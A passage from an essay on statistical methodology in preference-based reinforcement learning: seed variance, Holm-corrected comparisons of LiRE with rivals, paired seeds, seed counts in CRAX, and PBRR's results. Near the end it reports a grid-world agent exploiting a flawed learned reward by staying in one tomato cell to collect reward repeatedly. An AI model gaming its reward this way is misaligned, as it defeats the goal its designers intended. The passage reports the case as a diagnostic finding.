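The spread therefore seems to mix variation between seeds with variation between successive policies in one run, and only the variation between seeds belongs in the test. If all the printed variation lies between seeds, recomputing the standard deviations over six seeds instead of 30 scores makes them about 10% larger than printed, $t$ falls to 2.17, and the p-value is about 0.07. If half the printed variance came from differences within runs, $t$ would be 3.06 and the p-value about 0.02. Calculating the actual $t$ and p-value requires the six seed averages for each method.

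(The same uncertainty affects LiRE's lead over the reference agent on the task with a button behind a wall. In the extreme case, its 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 points instead of 7 to 39, so the lead stands.)

### Many comparisons at once

Sweep Into is one of eight tasks, and a table with many comparisons is likely to contain some significant differences by luck. In twenty independent tests of methods that are equally good, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. With eight tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

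The next table applies this to LiRE and its best rival on each task, with 500 labels. It treats all of the reported spread as variation between seeds, so the true t-values are at least as far from zero as those shown.

| Task | LiRE | Best rival | $t$ | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, behind a wall | 79.1 | 8.9 (IPL) | 8.7 | below 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Box close | 51.5 | 13.2 (SeqRank) | 3.8 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
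| Button press, from above | 67.2 | 34.7 (IPL) | 3.1 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Sweep | 77.5 | 94.1 (method of Shin and colleagues) | −3.1 | 0.015 | not reached |
| Sweep Into | 49.1 | 32.2 (IPL) | 2.2 | 0.07 | not reached |
| Dial turn | 79.1 | 68.7 (Preference Transformer) | 1.4 | 0.19 | not reached |
| Drawer open | 99.4 | 99.5 (SeqRank) | −0.2 | 0.87 | not reached |
| Lever pull | 95.7 | 95.7 (SeqRank) | 0.0 | 1.00 | not reached |

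On this cautious reading, LiRE's lead passes the test on two tasks. If half the printed variance lies within runs, its lead on pressing a button from above and its deficit on Sweep also pass. Its lead on Sweep Into fails either way. The table compares LiRE with the best of several rivals, chosen after seeing the results. This favours rivals that were lucky, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to LiRE. Six seeds were enough to establish the largest differences, but not a gap of 17 points.

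### Giving two methods the same seeds

Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by pairing them. If runs of methods A and B with the same seed tend to do well or badly together, the difference within each pair varies less than the scores do:

$$\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. With standard deviations of 15 and a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 15, and about 18 pairs are enough, instead of 36 runs per method.

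Two methods run with the same seed number may still have uncorrelated scores. Online agents soon choose different actions even when they start with the same random numbers, and their experience then has little in common. Pairing works when the methods share something that affects the score. In an offline study, researchers can give both methods the same labelled pairs, so that an unlucky set of labels hurts both. LiRE cannot fully share labels with ordinary methods, because each of its comparisons depends on the answers to earlier ones. If the correlation is close to zero, a paired test is slightly weaker than an unpaired one because it has fewer degrees of freedom.

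### What happened when researchers added seeds

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must collect reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior below a limit. The tasks don't involve preferences, but they run fast enough to make many seeds practical. A full PPO training run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes on a robot-arm task.

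One study trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and computed the 95% interval around each mean final score. Averaged over all tasks and algorithms, and over both reward and cost, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth help little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. Much of the early improvement comes from how confidence intervals are calculated. Going from three seeds to five reduces the standard error by only 23%, but the standard interval for small samples also multiplies that error by 4.3 with three runs and by 2.8 with five, because the spread is hard to estimate from so few runs. Together these effects predict that the interval will narrow by a little under half, which matches what Tomilin and colleagues found.

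Five seeds are also less adequate than the flattening curve suggests. With an interval of 22% around each average, two methods must differ by about 26% of their score before a test can distinguish them. If the spread stayed the same, 20 seeds would narrow the interval to about 9%. Many reported improvements fall between those two interval widths.

With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks and about 30% on three harder ones. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the other 17 varied more. A researcher who stopped at three seeds would have had no reason to think more were needed.

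Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first compared PBRR with other methods on three seeds, then ran PBRR and four other methods on six more seeds in all four environments. To save computation, they used fewer rounds of labelling for the added runs in three of the environments. They summarised the nine runs at each round by their interquartile mean (IQM) and computed intervals from 50,000 bootstrap samples.

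The main result held. On three of the four tasks, PBRR was significantly better than every rival in at least one round. On the fourth, a motorway traffic task, it was not significantly better than all of them in any round. No rival was significantly better than PBRR in any round once labelling had begun, and from the second round onwards PBRR's IQM was at least as high as every rival's on all four tasks.

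"At least one round" is a weak criterion because each comparison has several chances to meet it, and the researchers mention no correction for that. They appear to count a lead as significant when the two intervals don't overlap. With accurate intervals, that is stricter than a 5% test and would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. With bootstrap intervals from nine runs, the chance is closer to 2% for an ordinary average, and each extra round increases it. The nine runs also include the three that first suggested the result. Testing only the six new seeds, on a single number chosen beforehand such as the score in the last round, would have confirmed it more cleanly. PBRR's lead is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the results point in the same direction across rounds, competing methods and tasks.

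### Fewer contests

Jordan and colleagues base their argument on the resources that adequate comparisons require. If each run took the nine hours that SPEAR needed on Drawer Open, comparing two methods with 36 runs each would take 648 hours, or 27 days on one machine, for a single task and a single setting of each method. Human labels would cost far more than the computing. If every new method required such a comparison, few new methods would be published.

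Jordan and colleagues therefore also want researchers to run experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves, whether or not they rank it against others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide an example alongside their benchmark results. In a small grid world, an agent has to water tomatoes, and the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. The scores of a standard method that learned its reward from scratch kept rising and falling as it received more labels. When the researchers examined what it had learned after 1,800 comparisons, they found that the reward model rewarded every entry into a tomato cell, because the labels had always favoured the trajectory that visited more tomatoes. The agent therefore stayed in one cell and collected that reward repeatedly.

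This finding explains a failure that more seeds would only have measured more precisely. It also suggests an easy test, which is to add labelled trajectories in which the agent stays in one cell and see whether the behaviour disappears. The same paper also compares PBRR with random pair selection by proof, which requires no seeds. In a simple choice among $n$ actions, with suitable rewards, PBRR finds the best action after one comparison, while choosing pairs at random takes $n/2$ comparisons on average.

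Such results apply to larger tasks only if the same mechanism operates there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues only suspect that it does in their simulations of traffic, diabetes treatment and a pandemic, which are harder to inspect. The proof depends on rewards chosen to suit the method, and the paper includes a second example in which PBRR never finds the best action. Someone choosing between two methods for a robot arm still needs to compare them on a robot arm, with enough runs to detect a difference.
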